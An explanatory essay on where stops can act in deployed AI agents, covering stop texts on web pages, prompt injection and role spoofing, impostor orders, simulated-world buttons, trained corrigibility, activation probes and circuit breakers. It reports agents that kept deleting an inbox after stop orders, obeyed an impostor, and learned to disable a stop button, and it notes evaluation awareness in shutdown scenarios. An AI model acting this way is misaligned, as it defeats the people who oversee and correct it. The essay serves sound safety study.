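# Where to place interruption points in deployed AI systems

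## What a stop is and where in an AI system it can act

An interruption of an AI system is an outside intervention that pauses, redirects or ends what the system is doing while it runs. When a chatbot user closes the window, nothing further happens. Interruption became an engineering problem when companies began to sell agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by operating other software. An agent can send emails, change files, file claims and run commands on a computer. Someone who wants to stop one has to know exactly what to switch off, which is not always obvious because an agent's parts often run on different computers controlled by different firms.

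Two of those parts matter most, the model and the program. The model is the trained network, and by itself it only turns inputs into outputs. The program, which engineers often call a harness, is ordinary software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its outputs. Often a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs the model in a data centre, while the deployer, the firm or person that puts the agent to work, runs the program on a laptop or an office server. The model can stop while the program keeps running, or the reverse.

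### One step of an agent

In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a user asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The cycle that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also fits this task.

1. Input arrives. The program puts together one long text: standing instructions, a list of the tools on offer, everything that has happened so far, and the newest item, here a photographed hotel bill. It sends all this to the provider's server.
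2. The model computes. It produces its output in small pieces of text, called tokens, one after another, so there is an interval in which a response has begun and is not yet complete.
3. The model emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its details: submit this claim, this hotel, this amount.
4. The program executes the call. It logs in to the company's expense system with a credential (a password, key or token that lets it use an account or service) and submits the claim.
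5. The result comes back. Perhaps the expense system has rejected the bill for exceeding the nightly limit. The program adds that message to the record and sends the longer record to the model as the next input.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and control then returns to the user. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before the user gets another turn.

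An interruption point is any place on this path, or in the equipment beneath it, where someone can apply an interruption.

| Place | What a stop there does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Withholds or changes what the model receives, or adds an order to stop | User or deployer |
| Inside the model | Alters the computation or breaks it off before the output is complete | Provider, or a deployer that runs its own copy |
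| Actions | Blocks a tool call before execution, or revokes the credential the call needs | Deployer, or the owner of the account or service |
| Program | Ends the cycle, so that nothing more goes to the model and nothing more comes out as action | Whoever runs the program |
| Machines and power | Halts the servers, chips or electricity on which the model or the program depends | Data-centre operator, provider or deployer |

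Other writers divide the system slightly differently. Anthropic counts four components (model, harness, tools and environment) and calls each "a potential point of oversight", but by "harness" it means the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, uses the same word for the whole layer of running software between the model's output and any outside effect. It separates this layer from the environment (the files, browsers and databases on which the agent acts) and from the platform (the commercial channel through which customers get the agent). Changing the harness in Anthropic's sense could mean rewriting an instruction, which doesn't execute anything, while stopping it in Liu's sense means ending the running process that does.

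### How output becomes action

Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Perez (2026) builds a legal argument on this fact in *The Law of Stop*. When a model is asked to send an email, it only outputs a further request, and the program that holds the account determines whether the email is sent. Output in which a model resists its own shutdown likewise has no effect until the program executes it, and in executing it the program works as its designers intended. But the program is conventional software, so conventional measures stop it. An administrator can revoke its credential, close its account or cut its connection, whatever the model outputs.

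This argument seems right, and it explains why so much practical work on stopping agents deals with permissions and accounts rather than the model's dispositions. But it is easy to read too much into the argument, for two reasons.

"The program" is usually several programs. As Perez acknowledges in a footnote, a deployed system includes software that drives the model, connectors that pass on its tool calls, and the services that receive those calls. According to Anthropic's documentation, some tools run in the deployer's own code, which can therefore refuse each call. Web search and code execution run in a separate cycle on Anthropic's servers, where a single request can set off several searches or executions before any response reaches the deployer. The deployer can leave such a tool out of the request, but it usually sees the individual calls only after they have finished, too late to stop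 them. Codex has a similar division. Its sandbox, a set of limits on which files and network connections a command may touch, covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

The other reason is the program's permissions. A coding agent's program may run nearly any command on its machine. If the stop mechanism is on that machine too, the model's output can reach it through the program even when nothing malfunctions. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. Independence is a convenient name for this property, the degree to which a stop works without the cooperation of the system it is meant to stop and beyond that system's reach. A kill command on the agent's own laptop has little independence, while a bank's freeze on the account from which the agent pays has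 a good deal.

### Interruption and its neighbours

Stops are much older than software. Perez starts his history with an 1893 US law that required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed, and with the red button beside an escalator, which anyone present may press. Unlike a train or an escalator, a learning machine might adapt to being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave this problem its standard form. Orseau and Armstrong considered agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjust their behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, and asked how to ensure that such agents learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

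The paper dealt with what an agent learns from being interrupted. Newspapers misleadingly reported it as Google's "big red button", though installing a button is the easy part. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, pointed out that the method changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it does not address a system that predicts it will be switched off and acts on that prediction beforehand.

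The 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong also defines an interruption more broadly than a halt, a distinction that engineers of present-day agents need. In their scheme, an outside signal temporarily imposes a different policy (a rule for choosing actions), which might make a robot step back from a cliff or cease all motion. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test environments for learning agents, likewise distinguishes overriding an agent's action from forcing the agent to stay where it is. An override is an interruption that replaces the system's chosen action with another one. It can be the only sensible kind of interruption for a machine in motion, because a car that stops computing at speed becomes more dangerous.

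A pause keeps what the system needs to continue later. Anthropic's server-side cycle has a built-in pause. When the model reaches a cap on the number of rounds, the server returns the unfinished work with a marker for a paused turn, and the deployer's program can send the record back to let the model continue. A shutdown ends the run. Neither undoes anything, and either can happen while an action is incomplete. Suppose the user stops the expense agent just after the program has submitted the hotel bill and before the reply arrives. The claim is then an action in flight, sent but not yet complete, and the agent's record does not show whether it went through. An agent that resumes from that record may well submit the bill twice. Liu lists repeated actions after an interruption among the practical failures of long-running agents and recommends that institutions make every state-changing action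 interruptible, resumable and reversible.

A refusal by the model can look just like an interruption to the user, since the work stops in both cases. Anthropic's documentation lists refusal among the ways the cycle can end, along with a finished answer and a limit on length. But nobody outside the model orders a refusal, and it happens only if the model's training produces it. The same is true when an agent stops to ask its user a question. Anthropic's usage research distinguishes these check-ins from user interruptions. On complex tasks, users interrupted Claude, Anthropic's model, only slightly more often than on simple ones, while Claude checked in roughly twice as often. Check-ins don't show a deployer that people can stop the agent.

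Unlike the other measures, which act on a run, withdrawal from the market acts on a product. In the clearest case so far, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. On 12 June, as Perez recounts, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A method of bypassing safeguards had prompted the order. Access returned in stages, ending with worldwide redeployment on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against that method. Such a withdrawal also halts any agent that depends on the model, whatever the agent is doing, because its next request fails.

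More recent usage covers more than halting. A consensus document from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, written by researchers, companies and government institutes from 13 countries, defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an agent's actions at any point. It adds that the agent must be unable to tamper with the mechanisms. Protection against tampering belongs in the definition because it is the same requirement as independence. Reversing an agent's actions is a separate job from stopping it, because ending a program does not recall a payment or an email. Undoing either depends on the bank or the recipient. The document therefore makes whoever controls the environment in which the agent acts responsible for reversing its effects.

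### Five questions to ask of an interruption point

Perez asks five technical questions about any stop: what it can halt, where it acts, who carries it out, how quickly it works, and what collateral harm it risks. He also asks the legal questions of who has the authority to order it and on what evidence. The technical questions matter most when comparing places within an AI system. A stop that does well on one can do badly on another. For example, cutting the power works whatever the model does, but it also halts everything else on the same machine.

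1. Does the order arrive? A message typed to an agent reaches the model only when the program next builds an input, and an order sent over a network needs the network. It also has to come from the right person. Perez reports a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. Orseau and Armstrong had foreseen the need for a restriction here. They wanted an agent that people could interrupt only in the ways its designers had specified, for instance with a digitally signed message.

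2. Does it take effect without the system's cooperation? Pressing a button and interrupting an agent are separate events. Orseau and Armstrong model the second one: the probability that the agent switches to the substitute policy once somebody has pressed. They place that probability in the agent, where a designer has to get it right. The word "stop" in a conversation works only if the model then produces suitable output. A revoked credential works regardless, provided the service checks it at every use.

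3. How fast is it? The clock starts when the harm does. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a Massachusetts transit station and could not free himself. By Perez's account, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the machine, although a marked button was beside them the whole time. He died ten days later. Had someone pressed the button, the stop itself would have taken almost no time; noticing and deciding took the twenty minutes. With agents the same delay costs more steps. At an assumed rate of 20 tool calls a minute, ten minutes of hesitation lets through 200 actions.

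4. How much else does it stop? The June 2026 order concerned foreign nationals and took two models away from every user, because the company had no narrower control to apply. In a chemical plant the side effects can be worse than the fault, since an abrupt halt can cause the very release that the operators wanted to prevent.

5. Can the activity continue by another route? Codex sends the full record of the task with every request, and the address of the model server is a setting in the program. If one provider cuts the agent off, anyone who holds the record can point the program at another compatible server and carry on. The reverse gap opened in July 2026, when some 700 OpenAI agents in an internal test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it at its own end without knowing where it came from. It had no hold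 on the program that was running the agents. OpenAI did, and according to Perez it took another four days to trace the attack to its own test.

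## Stopping a system through its inputs

Someone who controls a system's inputs can stop it in three ways. The first is to add a message, usually an order to stop in ordinary language, which works only if the model reads it and then produces suitable output. The second is removal, as when an administrator mutes an agent's chat channel or a technician covers a robot's camera. This works only if the program does nothing when it receives no input. The third is substitution, which replaces the input with false data so that the system carries on in a simulated world where it can do no damage. This doesn't require the model to obey, but the false data must be convincing.

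### Telling the system to stop

A written instruction to stop can fail because it never reaches the model, or because the model reads it and continues anyway. It can also work for someone who isn't authorized to give it. An outside observer can't tell the first two problems apart, as a widely reported case from February 2026 shows.

Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, and to do nothing until she said so. It started deleting the inbox. She twice ordered it to stop, in different words, then ran to the computer and killed the processes there. Fortune (2026) quoted her as saying "I couldn't stop it from my phone", and Krebs on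 Security (2026) described the screenshots of her orders.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a large inbox fills that window, the program compresses the older part of the record and loses details. Yue's order to wait was probably lost this way while the main task remained. Tom's Hardware reached that conclusion, following people who replied to her.

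The later orders are harder to explain. They may have sat in a queue while the deletions ran, waiting for the program to build the model's next input. Or the model may have received them and continued anyway. The coverage doesn't show which happened. The fault, and so the remedy, would be in the program in the first case and in the model in the second.

PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* reproduced a reply telling Yue that the word "stop" on its own makes OpenClaw abort whatever it is doing. Yue had typed several variations but never the word alone, which PC Gamer found strange enough to wonder whether the episode was real. If the reply is right, the single word acts on the program, while a longer sentence typed into the same text box is just more text for the model to interpret, and a panicking user can't be counted on to remember the difference.

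### How often models obey

In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) measured whether agents obey a stop message separately from whether the message reaches them. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, models a defender who finds another person's agent misusing a website and has no access to the agent's model or program. The defender can only put a message on a page. Delivery fails if the agent's program drops the message when it converts the page, cuts it for length, or never opens that page. To exclude these failures, the researchers placed the message on the second page of every run and used one fixed method of reading pages. The halt rates are therefore upper limits on what a website owner could achieve.

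The benchmark has 550 harmful prompts in eight scenarios. Five scenarios (bias, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity and misinformation) come from the earlier SafeArena benchmark and have 50 prompts each. Three new scenarios, with 100 prompts each, cover collecting personal data, writing socially divisive content and scanning websites for vulnerabilities. Known jailbreak patterns disguise every request, because agents tend to refuse blunt requests before they reach the stop text. Another 250 tasks, also from SafeArena, are benign and test how the stop text affects a legitimate agent.

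Four agent configurations were tested on these tasks. The default agent read pages as text, the second had standing instructions to ignore stop signals on web pages, and the third also processed images. Each of these three ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. The fourth used a version of Qwen3.5 with its safety training removed.

The four stop texts work on different principles. The first is a handwritten command that imitates a message from the platform, and the second is a legal notice citing computer-misuse statutes. The third is a string of characters optimised to make a small Llama model refuse. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from a two-stage search in which a language model drafted candidates and an algorithm picked the one that worked best against a panel of other models.

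Lee and colleagues counted a halt only if the agent stopped when it first encountered the text, before taking any harmful action. They excluded runs in which the model had already refused. On average, AutoGuard halted 47.1% of the remaining runs, the handwritten command 46.3%, the legal notice 22.6% and the optimised string 3.7%. Halt rates varied widely between models. In the table, the first three columns of figures give AutoGuard's halt rates in per cent, and the last gives the average for all four texts across all configurations of that model.

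| Model | Default agent | Instructed to disregard stop signals | Also processes images | Average, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82.8 | 18.5 | 91.3 | 46.2 |
| Grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 32.3 | 98.1 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3.6 | 47.8 | 13.5 | 65.1 | 25.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 22.4 | 1.3 | 25.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5 without safety training | 39.5 | not run | not run | 19.0 |

The middle column matters most because it shows that an instruction written in advance by the agent's deployer removes most of the effect. A malicious deployer has every reason to write one, so the method is weakest against the people it is meant to stop. It still halts some runs when the model's safety training has been stripped out. In that case AutoGuard halted 39.5% of runs and the command 36.4%, but the legal notice only 0.2%. Lee and colleagues think that the stripping removed the model's deference to law and its refusals of user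 requests, but didn't affect its responsiveness to page text. That is plausible, though the benchmark doesn't test it separately.

It is also unclear how many harmful runs the texts prevent. With no stop text, Qwen3.6 completed 60.5% of the harmful tasks. With the optimised string on the page, it completed about 90% in all three configurations. An ineffective string shouldn't make an agent more likely to finish a harmful task, so the two sets of runs are probably not comparable. Each combination also ran only once. The figures are good enough to rank texts and models, but a 48% halt rate does not mean the text prevented 48% of the harm.

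Stop text severely disrupts legitimate agents. Lee and colleagues measured this only on GPT-5.2, which completed 78.7% of the benign tasks when the pages had no stop text. AutoGuard cut that to 22.0%, the legal notice to 1.6% and the command to 0.8%. With the optimised string, the model still completed 48.4%, mainly because that string hardly stops anything. They suggest placing the text only where misuse does most damage, such as payment pages, account settings and bulk exports. This limits the number of pages on which legitimate agents fail, but the text still stops nearly every agent on those pages.

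A deeper problem with relying on page text is that attackers use the same channel for prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an agent will read. Training an agent to ignore commands in web pages protects its user from attackers but also disables the website owner's stop. If those defences improve, these halt rates should fall. Lee and colleagues regard the texts as a stopgap until websites and agents share an authenticated channel for stop orders.

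### Who may give the order

An agent that obeys every order to stop has the opposite weakness. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty researchers interact with a group of OpenClaw agents for two weeks and encouraged the researchers to break things. The agents had email accounts and a Discord server, and could run commands on their own virtual machines. The impostor case that Perez cites comes from this study.

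The target was an agent named Ash, whose owner appears in the study as Chris. A researcher who was not the owner asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" in the same channel. Ash refused again, because Discord gives each user a permanent ID that stays the same when the display name changes. Then the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash's input there did not include the earlier conversation, with its warning signs, and Ash accepted the impostor as its owner based on the name and tone.

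Ash followed the impostor's orders to delete the files that held its memory, its tool settings and its record of dealings with people, and to hand over administrative access. It is less certain that Ash completed a shutdown. Shapira and colleagues list a system shutdown among the orders it obeyed, but in a screenshot caption they write only that it began to prepare one.

Agents can also pass on illegitimate stop orders. In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules kept in an online document that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added a day for "security tests", and Ash followed the new rule by sending another agent a manipulative email meant to make it shut down.

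Shapira and colleagues propose writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that it is available in every channel. This would have exposed the impostor on Discord, but other platforms may offer no such ID. The proposal also leaves the checking to the model, and these agents could rewrite their own instruction files. The program should do the check instead, because it can compare an ID or verify a digital signature before the model receives anything. It could verify Orseau and Armstrong's signed interruption message in this way.

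Even then, a forged order can reach an agent through the emails, web pages and documents it reads, any of which may contain text that looks like a message from its user. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models treat such fake user messages as real ones. It uses everyday tasks in which an agent fetches information with one tool and then changes something with another. Without an attack, every model chose the correct tool call more than 95% of the time, so confusion about the task itself can explain few of the failures under attack. Some tools can filter or escape the characters that make text look like a user's message. A stop order that bypasses the model doesn't depend on this defence.

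Authentication causes delay. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator because the person nearest the accident is usually a stranger. Perez notes that anyone can also press it without cause, and that a sudden halt can itself injure riders. An agent's designer can reduce this conflict between stopping quickly and preventing misuse by separating the powers that Ash's impostor obtained together. Many people could have the right to pause an agent, provided a pause destroys nothing and cannot leave a dangerous process half-finished. Resuming it, deleting its files or changing its owner should require proof of identity. A stranger who pauses the agent without cause would then inconvenience the owner, who would not lose data or control.

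### Taking the inputs away

Cutting off a system's inputs looks simpler, because a language model computes only when its program sends it something. In another episode from Shapira and colleagues, a researcher with a genuine grievance about a privacy breach pressed the agent Ash to leave the chat server. Ash agreed and announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. But it still answered each time someone new addressed it, because it had no means of filtering incoming messages or halting its own processing. Muting the channel would have ended the conversation at once.

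But people are only one source of input. Tool results also prompt the model, so an agent in the middle of a task can continue for a long time without a message from anyone. OpenClaw also has timers. By default, a "heartbeat" prompts the model every thirty minutes to work through a checklist, and scheduled jobs can start at fixed times. Bugs often made both fail during the study, but an owner can't rely on that. Stopping such an agent through its inputs means cutting off messages, tool results and timers, which is close to stopping the program itself.

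Cutting off only some of a system's inputs may achieve little, because a tool that fails usually returns an error, which is also an input. When a download failed for Mira, another agent in the study, it diagnosed the problem and tried other sources until one worked. This persistence is useful when the fault is ordinary but unwelcome if someone caused the fault in order to stop the agent.

Removing only part of an agent's input can make it less restrained. Ash lost its grounds for suspicion when the conversation moved to a new channel, and Yue's agent apparently lost its order to wait when the program compressed the record. Both agents kept their abilities without the information that had restrained them.

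Moving machines are hard to stop by cutting off their inputs. The program that controls a vehicle typically runs on a clock and sends commands to the motor, brakes and steering many times a second, whether or not new sensor data has arrived. If the cameras go dark and the last image stays in memory, a policy that maps situations to actions will choose the same action again because its input hasn't changed. If the planning software has already laid out a path for the next few seconds, the controller can follow it without new sensor data. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car that follows an old plan for two seconds travels about 56 metres, and in that distance the road may bend or the car in front may brake.

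The designer can avoid this by giving the controller a separate rule for missing or outdated data. A car can brake hard without sensor data, but it may then stop in a fast lane or on a level crossing. Pulling over gently is better, but it requires the sensors that the stop has cut off. Cutting off sensor data is therefore a poor way to stop a vehicle. Whoever takes over needs to see the road, so the data should keep flowing to a person or a simpler controller even after the AI system has lost it.

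### Substituting a simulated world

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes an arrangement of this kind for reinforcement learning robots. The goal is a button that takes control of the robot's body away from the learning system without teaching the system to avoid the button.

Their agent uses Q-learning. It keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s, which estimates how much reward will follow. After each step it corrects the entry:

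Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ discounts later rewards. Since each entry is updated using the best entry in the next situation, a loss spreads backwards to the steps that led to it. If pressing the button takes the robot away from rewarding work, the values of the situations just before the press fall, and disabling the button becomes more valuable by comparison.

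The modified button prevents the learner from experiencing that loss:

1. When the operator presses it, the robot's software replaces the real sensor data with data from a simulation of the same place and task.
2. The agent's motor commands go to a simulated body.
3. The real body halts and switches to remote control, so that the operator can drive it to safety. Meanwhile the agent goes on collecting simulated reward.
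4. When the operator releases the button, the software duplicates the agent. One copy, which can no longer learn, drives the real body back to work. The other stays in the simulation and keeps learning.
5. Once the real body reaches a situation that gives the highest reward the agent has ever observed, the software ends the simulation, transfers the learned table to the agent in the real body and lets learning resume there.

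The last step includes a wait because a learner that returned while the robot was still on its way back would register a drop in reward, which would spread back through the table.

Riedl and Harrison tested interruptions in a small grid world. The agent earned 10 points for each step on a work square and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere, over 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps. A simulated human walked around and occasionally pressed a button to interrupt the agent, which could disable the button by going to it. Without interruptions, the agent scored 9,967, the maximum. When interruptions began only after training, its score fell to 5,655, but it never touched the button because it had never learned that presses lowered its score. When interruptions occurred during training, it learned to disable the button and scored 9,945. The detour to the button took 22 points off the maximum score but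 avoided a loss of more than 4,000.

With the modified button, the agent again scored 9,967 by its own count and left the button alone, although its body spent 263 steps away from the work square. Without the gradual return, the score dropped to 9,758. The agent still did not disable the button in that layout, but it always did in a second layout, where the button was closer and idle steps carried no penalty. The full procedure prevented this in the second layout too.

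These results come from a world that is trivial to copy. A real robot needs a simulation that matches its cameras and depth sensors and reproduces the real results of its actions. The agent may come to associate the button with failure if work in the simulation is harder, or learn to get itself interrupted if it is easier. Riedl and Harrison do not formally prove that the method works in general.

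Noticing the button is harmless in itself. In the grid world, the agent could register that someone had pressed it, but its reward continued, so it had nothing to learn from the press. But if an agent has a real-world goal, such as stacking a certain number of real boxes, and can tell the simulation from reality, it can also work out that its time in the simulation stacks no boxes. It then has the same reason to prevent a press as it would with an ordinary button. This is plausible, as Lee and colleagues cite audits of Anthropic's Claude Mythos that found signs of unspoken awareness of being under evaluation in shutdown scenarios.

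The agent's body stays where it is as long as the agent's commands go only to the simulation. Cutting off the commands halts the body, so this is really a stop at the system's actions, and the false inputs only protect what the agent learns afterwards. Both protections depend on keeping the switching circuit or code out of the agent's reach. Riedl and Harrison concede that they can guarantee nothing if the agent can inspect and change that circuit or code.

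Returning from a simulation to the real world is harder for an office agent than for an agent in a grid world. A Q-learning agent in a grid world treats its sudden change of position as an odd jump and carries on, but a language-model agent works from a written record. If the expense agent from the first section spent ten minutes in a simulation, its record would contain confirmations for claims that no one received. The operator would have to delete those entries before letting the agent resume, and the ten-minute gap could reveal the switch to the agent.

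## Stopping a system inside the model

There are two ways to stop a system inside the model. Training can teach the model to respond to an order to stop with output that ends the task. Or the provider can attach a mechanism that reads or changes the model's internal activity and cuts off the output, whatever the model would have written next. Lee and colleagues call both an internal kill switch because both require privileged access to the model. But the trained response fails if the model doesn't follow the order, which is the case the mechanism is meant for.

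### Training a model to accept a stop

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its model to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic published it on 21 January 2026, according to *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, by Mor, Abend and colleagues.

Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to undermine the ability of its legitimate principals to correct, retrain or shut it down. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users, each within its own role. If one of them tries to stop an action or pause the model, Claude may object openly but may not lie, sabotage the work or copy itself elsewhere to prevent the stop. This rule takes priority over Claude's ethical judgement, even when Claude is confident in that judgement.

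They justify the priority by comparing four cases. A model with good values loses little by also accepting correction, because the two will rarely conflict badly. If the model's values are bad, accepting correction averts disaster. A model that resists correction may do no harm if its values are good, but that would be luck, because no one can yet check those values well. A model with bad values that also resists correction could be catastrophic.

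This is a good reason to want the disposition, but a model whose values went wrong in training might not have it, because the same training instils both. The disposition matters most in that case. Askell and Carlsmith try to separate it from Claude's other values by asking Claude to value safety for its own sake, whether or not it accepts their reasons. They also concede that training is far from perfect and that Claude may turn out less trustworthy than they describe.

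A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* objects that giving a model complicated goals removes a useful warning sign. If a developer trains a model only to follow instructions, any failure to cooperate is a sign that something has gone wrong. A model with ethical commitments may refuse because its training worked, so the developer can no longer tell whether a refusal is a fault. The objection seems weaker for stopping than for other instructions, because Askell and Carlsmith let Claude decline to take part in a task but not resist a halt. Under their scheme, resistance to a legitimate order to stop is still a clear warning sign.

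They do make an exception for a compromised chain of authority, for instance if someone has stolen the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the network. Claude then no longer has to support oversight by the people in control. Few people would want a model to serve thieves, but the exception leaves the model to judge who is legitimate. The agent Ash got that judgement wrong when it accepted an impostor as its owner based on a display name.

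A stop trained into the model is never independent, however well the training goes, because the network that must carry it out is the one being stopped. The order also has to arrive as input, so it is subject to the delivery problems that Yue's inbox illustrates. Lee and colleagues found that some models obey far more readily than others. One practical advantage is that the disposition to stop stays with the model in every program that uses it, until someone retrains the model to remove it.

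### Reading the model's activity

As a model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. The activations hold whatever the network has computed about the text so far. A linear probe is a very small classifier that adds them up with different weights:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations at one token, each weight w sets how much its activation counts, and b is a constant. If z exceeds a chosen threshold, the software that serves the model stops generating. Researchers often convert z into a probability between 0 and 1 first, which changes only the scale of the threshold.

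The probe's weights come from labelled examples of harmful and harmless conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that each label covers a whole conversation, but a probe that halts an answer midway must judge it token by token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to weapons. Ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful.

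Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic changed the training in two ways. They averaged the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single spike doesn't trigger a halt. They also gave the most weight to errors on the tokens with the highest scores. The probe then receives no penalty for scoring the shared opening as harmless, but a large penalty for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation.

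Probes add little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate model reading the same text takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed changing the model's activations, which a probe leaves as they are. The method adds a small set of weights, called an adapter, to a model and trains the adapted model on two collections of text. On harmful text, a penalty pushes its activations away from the original model's until the two are at right angles, and so have nothing in common. On ordinary text, a second penalty keeps the activations as close to the original as possible. When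 the trained model begins a harmful answer, its activations diverge from those that would have produced the rest, and the answer turns into nonsense or a refusal.

Across a range of attacks, the method cut compliance with harmful requests by an average of 87% for Mistral-7B and 90% for Llama-3-8B, both small open models. Scores on standard tests of ability fell by less than 1%. The method also worked on tool calls. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, and compliance fell by more than 80% even when they forced the model to begin its response with the name of the tool.

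They also compared changing the model's internal activity with only reading it. Across five settings, harmful requests succeeded on average 80.6% of the time against the original Mistral model, 19.0% with a linear probe that halted generation, 14.3% with a slightly larger probe, and 11.2% with the circuit breaker. Reading the activity and halting generation therefore achieved most of the reduction. Both approaches also caused false alarms. On Llama-3, either one raised refusals in a set of ordinary chats from 2.2% to 6.2%. But the comparison favors the probes, because the attackers didn't know about them and didn't try to evade them.

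Later testing only partly supported the robustness claims for circuit breakers. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate for a stronger version of one attack that Zou and colleagues had tested. That attack requires direct access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a more favourable result for models that perform badly on purpose unless they receive a password. One technique for recovering the hidden ability restored 99% of it in an ordinary locked model and none of it in models with a circuit breaker. Further training recovered no more than a small part. The ability was still there, and removing the circuit breaker's adapter returned the model to the ordinary lock. A circuit breaker can therefore withstand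 some quite invasive methods, but it does not stop someone who has the weights and can remove it.

Another weakness of the method for stopping agents is that it spoils the output without ending the run, so a program that receives nonsense may repeat the request. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that detects when the circuit breaker has tripped, ends generation and shows the user why.

### Probes in production

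By early 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both built probes for their commercial models. They use the probes against misuse by customers, which is a narrower task than stopping an agent that has gone wrong.

Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate models to read the model's inputs and outputs. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' replacement runs a linear probe on all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system blocks the rest of the answer if the weighted average of the two scores is too high.

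The team ran this system on live traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system's verdicts don't affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the compute of the single large classifier the team had tried first. Hired testers attacked the system for some 1,700 hours. One attack got past it on most of the target questions, but no attack succeeded on all of them.

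The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement, because the older figure came from a sample of whole conversations and the newer one from individual queries. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for a version of the older system on production traffic. The main gains are lower running costs and greater resistance to attack. Part of that resistance comes from combining two different kinds of monitor. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' mistakes did with each other, so pairing the probe with a classifier makes a common-cause failure less likely.

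Google DeepMind's probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested many designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, and their findings informed the probes the company now runs in its public products. The probes in the study process only the user's input, so they can prevent an answer from starting but can't stop one midway.

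Kramár and colleagues found that probes are fragile when real traffic differs from the training examples, and that long inputs are especially hard for them. The table gives error rates in per cent for two simple linear probes, the more elaborate probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor.

| Monitor | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns |
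|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 99.13 | 63.32 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 1.73 | 5.41 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.23 | 3.03 | 26.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.06 | 13.51 |

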